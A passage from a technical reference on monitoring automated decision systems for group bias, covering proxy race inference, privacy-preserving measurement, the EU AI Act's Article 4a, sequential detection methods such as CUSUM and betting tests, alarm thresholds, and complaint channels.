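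A reviewer can use these probabilities as weights, counting a person with a 75% probability of being Black as three-quarters of a Black applicant, or can set a cut-off and assign people to a group if their probability is high enough. In the CFPB's test, weighting overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, while a cut-off of 80% underestimated it by 25%. The cut-off missed 3,843 Hispanic applicants and wrongly included 1,084 other people.

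### How inference can hide or exaggerate a gap

Errors in group membership usually shrink a gap, because they mix the groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. If a quarter of the people labelled B really belong to A, and 5% of those labelled A really belong to B, the measured approval rates are

labelled A: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

labelled B: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%

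When inferred race labels put some people in the wrong group, a true gap of 20 points can appear as 14. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that this mixing also affects the regressions that audits use to compare people with similar incomes or risks, even when the labels are highly accurate overall.

The measured gap can instead be larger than the true one if the people the method mislabels differ from the rest of their group. Suppose group A has 900 people and a true approval rate of 80%, while group B has 100 people and a true rate of 60%. Half of group B lives in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group B. The method labels them correctly, and the lender approves 50% of them. The other half live in mixed neighbourhoods and have higher incomes. The lender approves 70% of them, but the method labels them A. The measured rates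 are then 79.5% for A and 50% for B, so the gap appears to be almost 30 points instead of 20.

Weighting can hide a real gap. If 100 people share a surname and a neighbourhood, and half belong to group A and half to group B, weighting counts each person as half A and half B. The calculation then gives both groups the same approval rate, even if the lender approved every A and refused every B. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites earlier mathematical work which found that weighting understates gaps when group membership still affects approval among people with the same predicted probability. A cut-off can overstate or understate the gap, depending on where the reviewer sets it. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives the error that remains, even in an unlimited sample, when a reviewer assigns everyone to their most probable group.

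Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which using inferred race overstated gaps, and other lending studies in which it understated them. According to *STRATA* (2025), Greenwald and colleagues found that such errors distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

The errors can be worst for particular subgroups. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared inferred with self-reported race in the six states' voter registers. A version of the method that also uses first names correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, partly because many women take a husband's surname. In North Carolina, it correctly classified 10.9% of Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared their new surname. Using their earlier surnames raised the share to 50.6%.

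These women also voted differently from others in their racial group. A newer statistical method, BIRDiE, corrects some errors of inference, but only if surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, address and other known characteristics. Marriage broke this condition, so BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent gap in party support between Asian men and women. An organisation that infers race should therefore check its results, separately for women and men, against a random sample of people who have stated their race.

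US federal regulators now have less use for the method. A rule effective from 21 July 2026 means the CFPB no longer recognises disparate impact under the main federal law on credit discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision. State insurance regulators, however, are moving towards using the method. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance to insurers both allow for inferring race.

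### Measuring gaps without revealing individuals

Randomised response protects people by deliberately falsifying some records. Suppose a computer switches 20% of people, chosen at random, to the other of two groups. Nobody looking at a single record can be sure that it is true, but a reviewer can still recover the total. If 26% of the altered records show group B, the true share is

(0.26 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 10%

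The protection makes the estimate less precise, so in this example the reviewer needs about six times as many records to estimate the share equally well. Randomised response is one form of differential privacy, a family of methods that add enough noise to make it hard to tell whether any one person's data went into a result.

LinkedIn combines randomised response with encryption. Its privacy team holds the estimates of members' race, and a product team holds the results of the AI system under test. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe how the two teams calculate group gaps without showing each other their data:

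1. The privacy team infers probabilities from surnames and zip codes and adds the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of them. It also adjusts the highest probabilities so that no member appears certain to belong to one group.
2. Each team encrypts its members' identifiers with its own key and passes them to the other team, which encrypts them again. An identifier encrypted with both keys looks the same whichever key came first, so the privacy team can match the two datasets without reading the identifiers.
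3. The product team's results stay encrypted in a form that still allows addition. The privacy team multiplies each result by the member's probability of belonging to a group and adds up the products.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

If three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of belonging to group B, and the system approved the first and third, the group's estimated approval rate is (0.9 + 0.1) / 1.4, or 71%. LinkedIn's system can match two datasets of 20 million members each in under an hour.

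Totals can still reveal an individual's result, because anyone who sees the total for 100 people and then for 99 of them can work out the missing person's result. LinkedIn therefore sets a minimum number of records and forbids repeated tests that change only a few entries. Members can also opt out.

Encryption does not correct errors in the inferred race, and LinkedIn had not yet corrected its results for the answers it changed. Badrinarayanan and colleagues demonstrated the error-rate test on a hypothetical model, so their figures do not show whether LinkedIn's own systems are biased. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so members must trust the company to follow its own rules. Meta brings in outside organisations to help run its encrypted calculations. Under a legal settlement, it built a system to even out who sees certain adverts. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance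 Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how that system infers race in batches and adds noise.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

EU law generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 4a, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It first covers providers of high-risk systems, who may use such data only where strictly necessary and only if they meet six conditions.

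| | Condition | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The provider must consider these first |
| (b) | Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Group data stays apart from case files |
| (c) | Strict, documented access controls and duties of confidentiality | Only named reviewers can open the data |
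| (d) | No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Sharing with an outside custodian becomes difficult |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Later checks may need new data |
| (f) | Records that explain why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | The provider needs a written justification |

Conditions (d) and (e) make monitoring harder. Ten hospitals that want to pool patients from a small ethnic group could not simply exchange their records under this exception. A provider that deletes its group data after correcting a bias cannot use it to check whether the bias returns. In both cases, counts for each group can often replace personal records.

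Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the processing must also be strictly necessary to deal with bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. One example in the law's introduction is scoring tools for public permits and licences, which could shut some groups out of public services. Organisations can already rely on the exception, although the main duties for high-risk systems start later.

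Article 4a states that the extension "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. A deployer that prefers not to know whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group can therefore collect no data without breaching Article 4a.

It is also unclear whether the exception for providers of high-risk systems covers data from live decisions. The exception refers to the duty in Article 10 to examine training, validation and testing data for bias. A provider could argue that recent live decisions are a new set of testing data. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans would be a good place to settle the question.

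### The privacy objection

Collecting ethnicity or health data to protect people also puts them at risk, because someone could steal the data or future managers could use it for another purpose. The people most at risk are often those the monitoring is meant to help, such as the non-Dutch nationals in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) represents the EU's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle but warned of abuse. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit it to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also accepted that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to the people whose data a system later processes, and even to society.

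The Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary" or, under the extension, "necessary and proportionate". The authorities asked for strict necessity, examples of systems outside the high-risk category, and a clear statement of whether the extension created a duty. The final law contains all three. It limits the extension to the kinds of harm listed above but does not use the authorities' phrase "sufficiently serious".

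The main reply to the objection is that nobody can correct a gap without measuring it. A model can disadvantage an ethnic group even when the records leave out ethnicity, because addresses, incomes and work histories carry much of the same information. Leaving ethnicity out mainly stops reviewers from noticing the harm, and it deprives the people affected of the evidence they would need to challenge it.

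Collecting group data is justified only if the organisation will act on what it finds. If it changes nothing, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools allows, applicants have given up sensitive information for little benefit. Before collecting any group data, an organisation should therefore decide who can suspend or correct the system. It should start with the least intrusive method that could detect a gap large enough to matter, such as a one-off survey of a random sample, and build a permanent database only if that method fails.

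## Detecting a bias that appears or grows

An organisation that has data on decisions, outcomes and group membership can recalculate the gaps between groups every month. These gaps will vary even if the system has not changed, because each month's data covers different people. The reviewer has to distinguish this noise from a real change early enough to limit the harm.

### A confidence interval for each month

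The simplest method treats each month as a separate test. The reviewer calculates the gap with a 95% confidence interval and investigates if the interval leaves out the accepted gap, which might be zero. For approval rates a and b, measured on m and n people, the interval is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n]

If a system approves 45% of 2,000 people in group A and 40% of 300 in group B, the gap is five percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 11, so chance alone could explain it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify takes a similar approach, recalculating bias measures for each period and sending an alert when the interval falls outside an allowed range.

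Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. An organisation that tests 10 groups on 4 measures every month runs 480 tests a year. At the 5% level, about 24 will raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong. Even a single measure for a single group has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

The reviewer can require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% by 480 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But this raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.9, so detecting the same gap takes nearly three times as many cases. Roy and colleagues use a milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

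Neither correction helps detect slow change. If a gap grows by a point or two a month, each month's figure may look acceptable, and a test that starts over every month discards the earlier evidence.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries that evidence forward. Factories have long used such charts to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment. For an accepted gap of 0.05, the chart could follow the rule

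S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + gap − 0.05 − 0.01)

with an alarm when S rises above 0.06. The 0.01 is slack, which absorbs small fluctuations. The chart never falls below zero, so a run of good months cannot build up credit that hides a later problem.

| Month | Gap | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 (alarm) |

A fixed limit of 0.10 on the monthly gap would never have raised an alarm. Without noise, the chart takes three months to detect a sudden, lasting gap of 0.09 and seven months to detect one of 0.07. It does not detect a steady gap of 0.06.

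Noise determines how often the chart raises a false alarm. Statisticians call the average time between false alarms the average run length. The table gives approximate figures for the chart above, assuming that the true gap stays at 0.05, group A is very large and the system approves about 40% of group B.

| Group B cases a month | Standard error of the gap | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
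| 270 | 3 points | 2 years |
| 600 | 2 points | 10 years |
| 2,400 | 1 point | Practically never |

An organisation with 40 such charts, one for each of 4 measures in each of 10 groups, would get about four false alarms a year if every group had 600 cases a month. If every group had 270, it would get about 21, almost as many as from the monthly tests.

An alarm threshold that works for one group can therefore fail for another. Roy and colleagues found the same problem when they ran CUSUM charts on simulated patients with 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the random set of patients than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set did not transfer to the next. A reviewer can set a threshold for each group by simulating many years of data, using the group's actual monthly numbers and keeping the true gap at its accepted level, and counting the false alarms.

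### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary statistical tests assume that the reviewer fixes the number of cases in advance and checks the result once. Monitoring breaks this assumption because the reviewer checks repeatedly and stops when the result seems alarming. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that allows the reviewer to check repeatedly and stop in this way.

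They imagine a gambler who sets out to show that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with $1. Decisions arrive in pairs, one from each group, and before each pair the gambler stakes a fraction λ of their money on group A doing better. With an approval counting as 1 and a refusal as 0,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

If the two groups have equal approval rates, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The reviewer can therefore check after every pair and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life.

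The invented system from the start of this reference approves 45% of group A and 31% of group B. With the stake λ fixed at 0.2, the gambler wins on 31% of pairs, loses on 17% and breaks even on the rest. The gambler's wealth typically grows by about 1.9% a pair and passes $20 after about 160 pairs. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in, and a negative stake is a bet on group B.

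Few organisations expect a gap of exactly zero, so the gambler can instead bet that the gap exceeds a tolerance. If it exceeds the tolerance by d, and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, the expected number of pairs before an alarm grows roughly in line with

(1 / d²) × log(1 / (d² × α))

With a tolerance of five points, a gap of seven points takes between four and five times as long to detect as a gap of nine. Greater protection against false alarms adds much less delay. Cutting α from 5% to 1% lengthens the wait for the nine-point gap by about 17%.

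Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, US census respondents and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate with each new batch of data reduced the false alarms but delayed detection. For a given rate of false alarms, the betting test nearly always detected bias fastest. It also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

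A confidence sequence offers the same protection in the form of a range. It gives a new range after every observation, and with 95% probability all the ranges contain the true gap. To look for a change, a reviewer can calculate one sequence forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest. If the two ranges no longer overlap, the gap has changed. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes this approach as suitable when the gap before the change is unknown.

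Betting works less well in long-running systems, because a gambler who has bet against a fair system for years may have little money left when a bias appears. *E-detectors* (2022) addresses this by starting a new gambler at every step and combining their winnings. If a new gambler starts with $1 each month and the alarm goes off when the gamblers' total reaches $120, false alarms come at least 120 months apart on average, whatever the distribution of the data. Forty charts would then produce at most about four false alarms a year. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the classic CUSUM is a special case of this method.

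The alternative is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as the single gambler does. Forty gamblers, each at the 5% level, would raise at most two false alarms on average over the systems' lifetimes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter limit often slows detection. For a system that will run for years, a known interval between false alarms is usually more practical.

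These methods can greatly reduce false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested three detectors on AI systems that grade text. On data with no change, a conventional rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, while a betting method raised them in about 3%. A relative of CUSUM also raised few false alarms, but it missed a subtle change and needed extra data for calibration. The study did not measure gaps between groups, but repeated testing also causes false alarms when monitoring those gaps.

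### Runtime monitors

Computer scientists who develop methods for checking aircraft software and networks during operation have adapted those methods to bias. A runtime monitor is a small program that reads each decision as it happens and updates its estimate of the bias. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that need no access to the model and estimate the bias as an interval with a stated level of confidence.

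They model the system and the people it judges as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. In their lending example, the states include the applicant's group, the credit score, the bank's decision and whether the borrower repaid. They do not give the monitor the probabilities of moving between states, but they assume that these probabilities stay the same.

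If some states, such as the credit score, are hidden, the monitor needs stronger assumptions. The process must have run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, and it must not move in a fixed cycle. Someone must also supply an upper limit on its mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering.

Henzinger and colleagues offer two guarantees. A pointwise monitor has at least a 95% chance of being right at any one moment, while a uniform monitor, like a confidence sequence, has at least that chance of being right throughout its run. Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise monitor will almost certainly be wrong at least once if it runs forever. A reviewer who acts on the first alarming result therefore needs the uniform guarantee. In the version for hidden states, the uniform guarantee makes the interval about 2.5 times as wide after 10,000 observations.

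The experiments covered only pointwise monitors, on simulated lending and college admissions. When the monitor could read every state, each update took 13 to 54 microseconds, and the monitor's intervals centred on the true values.

The monitor did much worse when the lender's states were hidden. The researchers simulated a lender with 171 hidden states and used a cautious upper limit of about 170,000 steps on the mixing time. After some 700 million steps, the estimated gap had nearly settled, but the guaranteed interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. The monitor would need about a trillion observations to bring the margin down to 0.1. A simpler measure, which takes approvals of each group as a share of all observations and compares the two shares, would need about four billion, which a bank recording a million observations a year would take 4,000 years to collect.

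Much of this comes from the cautious limit. In a smaller example, Henzinger and colleagues compared a limit of 205 steps with a tighter one of about 7.5. By their formula, the looser limit requires about 27 times as many observations for the same precision. An organisation would rarely know the mixing time of a real lending process well enough to use the tighter limit.

Because these monitors assume constant probabilities, they are also better at measuring a lasting bias than at detecting a new one. If the gap is five points for 24 months and then jumps to 15, the average over the whole history is only seven points six months later. A monitor can always report the gap so far, but Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can work out where the gap will settle without some assumption about how the system changes.

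### Auditing a model that keeps changing

Providers often update their models, so an audit can be out of date before the auditor finishes it. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines whether an auditor can approve some updates in advance.

In this set-up, the auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models that the owner might switch to. The auditor estimates the gap in approval rates, then looks for replacements that the owner could adopt with almost no change in that gap. A weak audit finds one such model, while a strong audit finds all of them.

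The number of cases depends on how many candidates there are and how flexible they are. For a finite list, the formula for a weak audit is of the order of

(18 / ε²) × log(8 × number of candidates / δ)

where ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With 100 candidates, an error of five points and a 5% chance, this comes to about 70,000 cases. Doubling the list adds only about 5,000, but halving the error quadruples the total.

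Ajarra and Basu measure the flexibility of an infinite family of models by counting the different ways it can treat the two groups. A straight line can sort three people on a chart into approved and refused in eight ways. If two belong to one group and one to the other, only five of those ways differ in how they treat the groups. Auditing the gap therefore takes no more information than learning the whole model, and can take less. If the family is infinitely flexible, neither kind of audit is possible.

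Tests of the method used a dataset of criminal defendants and another of school students. The original model was a logistic regression, and the possible replacements were neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students.

Advance approval covers changes to the model but not changes in the population. The auditor also needs to know which models the owner might use, and even a provider may not know that a year ahead. The method could reduce the number of full audits, but the organisation would still have to monitor live decisions.

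Running the old and new versions on the same past cases, which the contract should allow, avoids comparing different people. Ceross and Zhu (2026) warn in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that the confidence intervals can still mislead. In some of their simulations, the interval correctly showed that the gap had grown but often did not include the true size of the increase. They recommend deciding beforehand how large a change matters and reporting each group's error rates as well as the gap.

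### Small groups

A detector that monitors the whole population will barely respond to a change in a small group. In the surgical data of Davis and colleagues, women accounted for about 9% of the operations, so if the average prediction error for women had grown by ten points, the overall average would have risen by less than one point.

Separate charts for small groups are noisy. If a group has 20 cases a month and an approval rate of 40%, the margin of error on one month's rate is about 21 points. Combining 12 months of cases reduces the margin to about six points. But a longer window is slower to show a change. A 20-point fall that began three months ago would lower the 12-month rate by only five points.

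Pooling with related groups gives a quicker answer. The reviewer blends the subgroup's own rate with the rate for similar groups:

blended rate = (own approvals + k × related groups' rate) / (own cases + k)

Here k is the number of cases the related groups' rate should count as. If a system approves 5 of 20 women over 60 and 45% of people in related groups, a k of 40 gives a blended rate of 38%. The apparent gap shrinks from 20 points to seven. With 200 cases and the same 25% approval rate, the blended rate would be 28%, because the subgroup's own record gets more weight as cases accumulate.

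Blending prevents many false alarms, but it assumes that the subgroup resembles the groups it is blended with. At first, it will therefore hide a bias that affects only one subgroup, such as women over 60, so the reviewer should report the raw counts beside the blended rate. Ferrara uses a related approach, with a conventional test for large groups and, for small groups, a Bayesian test, which combines the data with prior assumptions.

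Some monitoring software leaves small groups out of its results. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a service that can hide groups below a minimum size to reduce noise. On invented data for 5,000 people, a minimum of 500 removed all 488 non-binary people. The margin of error on their approval rate would have been about four percentage points, so the software discarded a usable result. The minimum size should depend on the precision the reviewer needs, and the software's report should list the groups it leaves out.

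### Groups nobody named in advance

Bias can affect a group that nobody has chosen to monitor, such as young tenants who have recently moved. Six characteristics with four values each define 15,624 groups, counting every combination of one or more characteristics. Testing them all at the 5% level would flag about 780 by chance.

A reviewer can narrow the search by training a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. If it predicts many wrongful refusals among recent movers who rent, the reviewer has a group to examine. No method can search every possible group efficiently. Ajarra and Basu cite work by Hsu and colleagues, who showed that the problem is computationally hard even when the groups have simple boundaries and the data is well-behaved.

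The search will always find some group that looks badly treated, so the reviewer needs to check the result on fresh data. Reviewers usually search half of the records and test the few worst results on the other half. Testing five results at the 5% level would produce a false finding in about one search in four, which a reviewer can manage.

A confirmed gap still needs explaining. If it affects recent movers who rent, for example, the reason may be that many are migrants, that they supplied incomplete documents, or both. A search finds only groups that the recorded characteristics can describe. If the records don't show who needs an interpreter, bias against those people may appear only faintly, spread across several other groups.

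### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

Any method that tracks error rates must wait for outcomes. If outcomes take a year to arrive and the chart needs six months of them to detect a change, the alarm comes 18 months after the bias begins. Until then, the reviewer can follow decisions, scores, staff overrides and the mix of applicants.

In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a monitoring tool that reads a public EU database of content-moderation decisions. They calculated the share of the Google Play Store's moderation decisions that were automatic in each language in December 2025. The share stayed above 90% for Italian and English but often fell below 80% for German. At weekends, German moderation became almost fully automatic.

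These figures do not show which language group received worse decisions, because the database does not record whether a decision was right. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators. A monitoring period should also cover whole weeks, because the weekend pattern could make a month with five weekends look like a change in policy.

A change in the inputs is even harder to interpret. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a shop that predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale, which requires a new model. It might also be a fault in the shop's own data. The statistics look the same in each case, so whoever investigates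 the drop needs a record of campaigns, software changes and outside events.

Software can also estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. If approved applicants in group B have an average score of 0.75 and the scores are calibrated, about 75% of them should repay. But if layoffs hit an industry that employs many people in group B, perhaps only 60% will repay while their scores, and therefore the estimate, stay the same. A shift in scores can reveal that the population has changed, but detecting a change in how scores relate to repayment requires data on who repaid.

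### Setting the alarm threshold

A low threshold catches bias sooner and raises more false alarms. The best choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

yearly cost = false alarms a year × cost of each + chance that a bias begins in a year × months of delay × harm a month

Suppose the agency uses the earlier CUSUM chart for a group with 600 cases a month. A bias that raised the gap from five points to seven would lead to 12 more wrongful refusals a month. The agency values the harm of each one at $1,000 and estimates a 10% chance that such a bias begins in any year. A false alarm costs $20,000 because the agency pauses automatic decisions while it investigates.

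| Alarm when S exceeds | Time between false alarms | Delay in finding the bias | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.3 years | 4.4 months | $6,100 | $5,300 | $11,400 |
| 0.06 | 10 years | 6.4 months | $2,000 | $7,700 | $9,700 |
| 0.08 | 28 years | 8.3 months | $700 | $10,000 | $10,700 |
| 0.10 | 78 years | 10.3 months | $300 | $12,400 | $12,700 |

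The cheapest of these thresholds is 0.06. If the agency kept the system running during the investigation and a false alarm cost only $4,000, the cheapest would be 0.04. It therefore makes sense to use two thresholds. At the lower one, a reviewer checks the data and reads some files. At the higher one, the agency stops automatic refusals until it has an explanation.

Every threshold implies a value for the harm of a wrongful refusal, however uncomfortable it is to set one. The system's owner should not set these values alone, because claimants are the ones harmed by a late alarm. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often record monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes, where nobody else can question them. The monitoring plan should include the threshold and the reasons for it.

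The harm from a gap also differs between measures. Roy and colleagues compared three uses of hospital models. A missed case of sepsis can kill within hours, so a gap in missed cases deserves a low threshold, even if that causes extra reviews. For a model that predicts death in hospital, a gap in false positives also needs its own chart, because a false positive may lead doctors to start end-of-life conversations too early.

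When there are too many alarms, staff learn to ignore them. Leest and colleagues report that badly set thresholds commonly cause this alert fatigue. An organisation with 40 charts should add up the false alarms it expects from all of them and compare the total with the time reviewers have. It should repeat the calculation when case numbers change. If the group in the example shrank from 600 cases a month to 270, the same threshold of 0.06 would raise a false alarm about every two years instead of every ten.

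## Using complaints, incident reports and outside audits

A monitoring chart shows only the measures and groups that somebody chose in advance. Applicants, charities, journalists and researchers sometimes notice a bias that the organisation's own figures cannot show.

### What people outside can see

Complaints can reveal harms that approval rates miss, because those rates count unsuccessful candidates without showing how they were treated. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in an automated video interview supplied by HireVue. She then received feedback advising her to practise "active listening". Both companies rejected the allegations.

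Some people belong to groups that nobody recorded. If an agency's files don't show who needs an interpreter, for example, a charity that helps migrants may hear about the same problem from 20 claimants before the agency notices it.

People who never applied for a job are missing from the employer's hiring records. The campaign group Global Witness bought job adverts on Facebook without asking Meta to favour either sex. In the Netherlands, Meta's system showed an advert for receptionists almost entirely to women and one for mechanics almost entirely to men. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Meta disagreed with the French decision. A garage that monitored only its own applicants would have found few women among them and might have seen no gap between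 how it selected women and men.

### A complaints channel, step by step

People cannot complain about a system they don't know exists, so the decision letter should state that software scored the case, list the main information it used, and give a case number. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or supports a decision about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions. US applicants often learn less. In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, which scores candidates for employers, arguing that federal credit-reporting law entitles applicants to see such scores and dispute errors.

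People should be able to complain easily, whether by phone, on paper or through an advocate. They should only have to describe what happened, without alleging discrimination, because few applicants know how the system treated others. The organisation should also ensure, and tell people, that a complaint will not affect a pending claim.

Someone then sorts the complaints. Urgent cases, such as a stopped benefit, go straight to a caseworker. The sorter should also send the monitoring team any complaint that could reflect a wider fault, including routine ones about rejected documents or a form that won't accept a surname.

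The case number links each complaint to the logged decision, so one complaint can help uncover a problem that affects many people. Suppose a claimant complains that an agency refused her claim because she had no income, although she sent payslips. The agency checks the log and confirms that the system received an income of zero. It then finds 340 other claims with payslips attached and an income of zero. The agency had never thought to monitor weekly-paid workers as a group, but 290 of these claims came from them, and their payslips have a different layout.

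The complainant should receive a reply by a fixed date, because people who hear nothing are unlikely to report the next problem. The reply should explain what the check found and whether the decision will change.

The monitoring team counts complaints by group, using group data that caseworkers cannot access. It should count people as well as messages, because one organised campaign can produce hundreds of identical letters. Even a good complaints channel makes work for the people harmed, and Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the unsettled questions in monitoring.

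### Why raw counts mislead

The people a system harms most may be the least likely to complain. They may fear losing other benefits, have too little time, lack confidence in the language, or remember an earlier complaint that achieved nothing. The table shows an invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 200 (2%) | 120 (6%) |
| Share of those wrongly refused who complain | 30% | 5% |
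| Complaints | 60 | 6 |
| Complaints per 1,000 applicants | 6 | 3 |

The system wrongly refuses members of group B three times as often as members of group A, yet group B files half as many complaints per applicant. An agency that investigated the group with the most complaints would overlook the group with the higher rate of wrongful refusals.

To correct the counts, the agency has to know how often people in each group complain when they are wrongly refused. It can estimate the number of wrongful refusals in each group by having experts review randomly chosen refusals, as described earlier. Dividing each group's complaints by that number gives the complaint rates of 30% and 5%. The agency can then use these rates to interpret later complaints, but should repeat the review from time to time.

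Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024) studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. When several people report the same tree, the pace of the repeat reports shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report problems. A benefits agency cannot use this method, because usually only one person would report a refused claim.

### Testing whether a group is over-represented

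Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for use as reports arrive. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system, and flags the group if

share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a chosen multiple, such as 1.75. Over-representation alone doesn't prove greater harm, because some groups may simply report more. The test therefore needs an assumption about b, the most by which a group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. Then

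the group's rate of harm / the average rate of harm ≥ β / b

If no group over-reports by more than 25%, a group flagged at 1.75 suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

In the invented example, group B makes up 16.7% of applicants but only 9.1% of complaints, a ratio of 0.55, so the test would never flag it. But group B files only 0.05 complaints per wrongful refusal, against an average of 0.206, a ratio of 0.24. Dividing 0.55 by 0.24 shows that group B is wrongly refused at about 2.25 times the average rate. A flag from the test can therefore support an alarm, but the absence of one is little evidence that a group that rarely complains is being treated fairly.

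One version of the test uses the betting method described earlier. For each group, an imaginary gambler bets that the next report will come from that group:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (1 if the report is from the group, otherwise 0, minus β × share of users)]

The alarm sounds when a gambler's wealth reaches the number of groups divided by the permitted chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 10%, the threshold is $290 for 29 groups and $1,150 for 115 groups. At the same rate of growth, wealth takes only about a quarter longer to reach the higher threshold.

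Dai and colleagues first applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed the risk to young men. The researchers knew in hindsight which illness to look for. The database is also much fuller than a typical complaints inbox because it includes reports that doctors and manufacturers must file by law.

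The second trial used 2019 mortgage data on 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers had no real complaints to work with, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives average results for the betting version.

| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Flagged group's true relative harm | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | Flagged group's true relative harm |
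|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups did suffer more harm than average, even when most reports came from people whose finances might have justified a refusal. The theory did not guarantee this result. When everyone who was refused filed a report, one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.3 times the average. Dividing the test's threshold, β = 1.8, by 2.3 gives a guaranteed minimum of only 0.78 times the average harm. A faster version of the test, with β at 1.6, did worse when reports came mostly from people with poor finances. It raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups suffered only 1.05 times the average harm.

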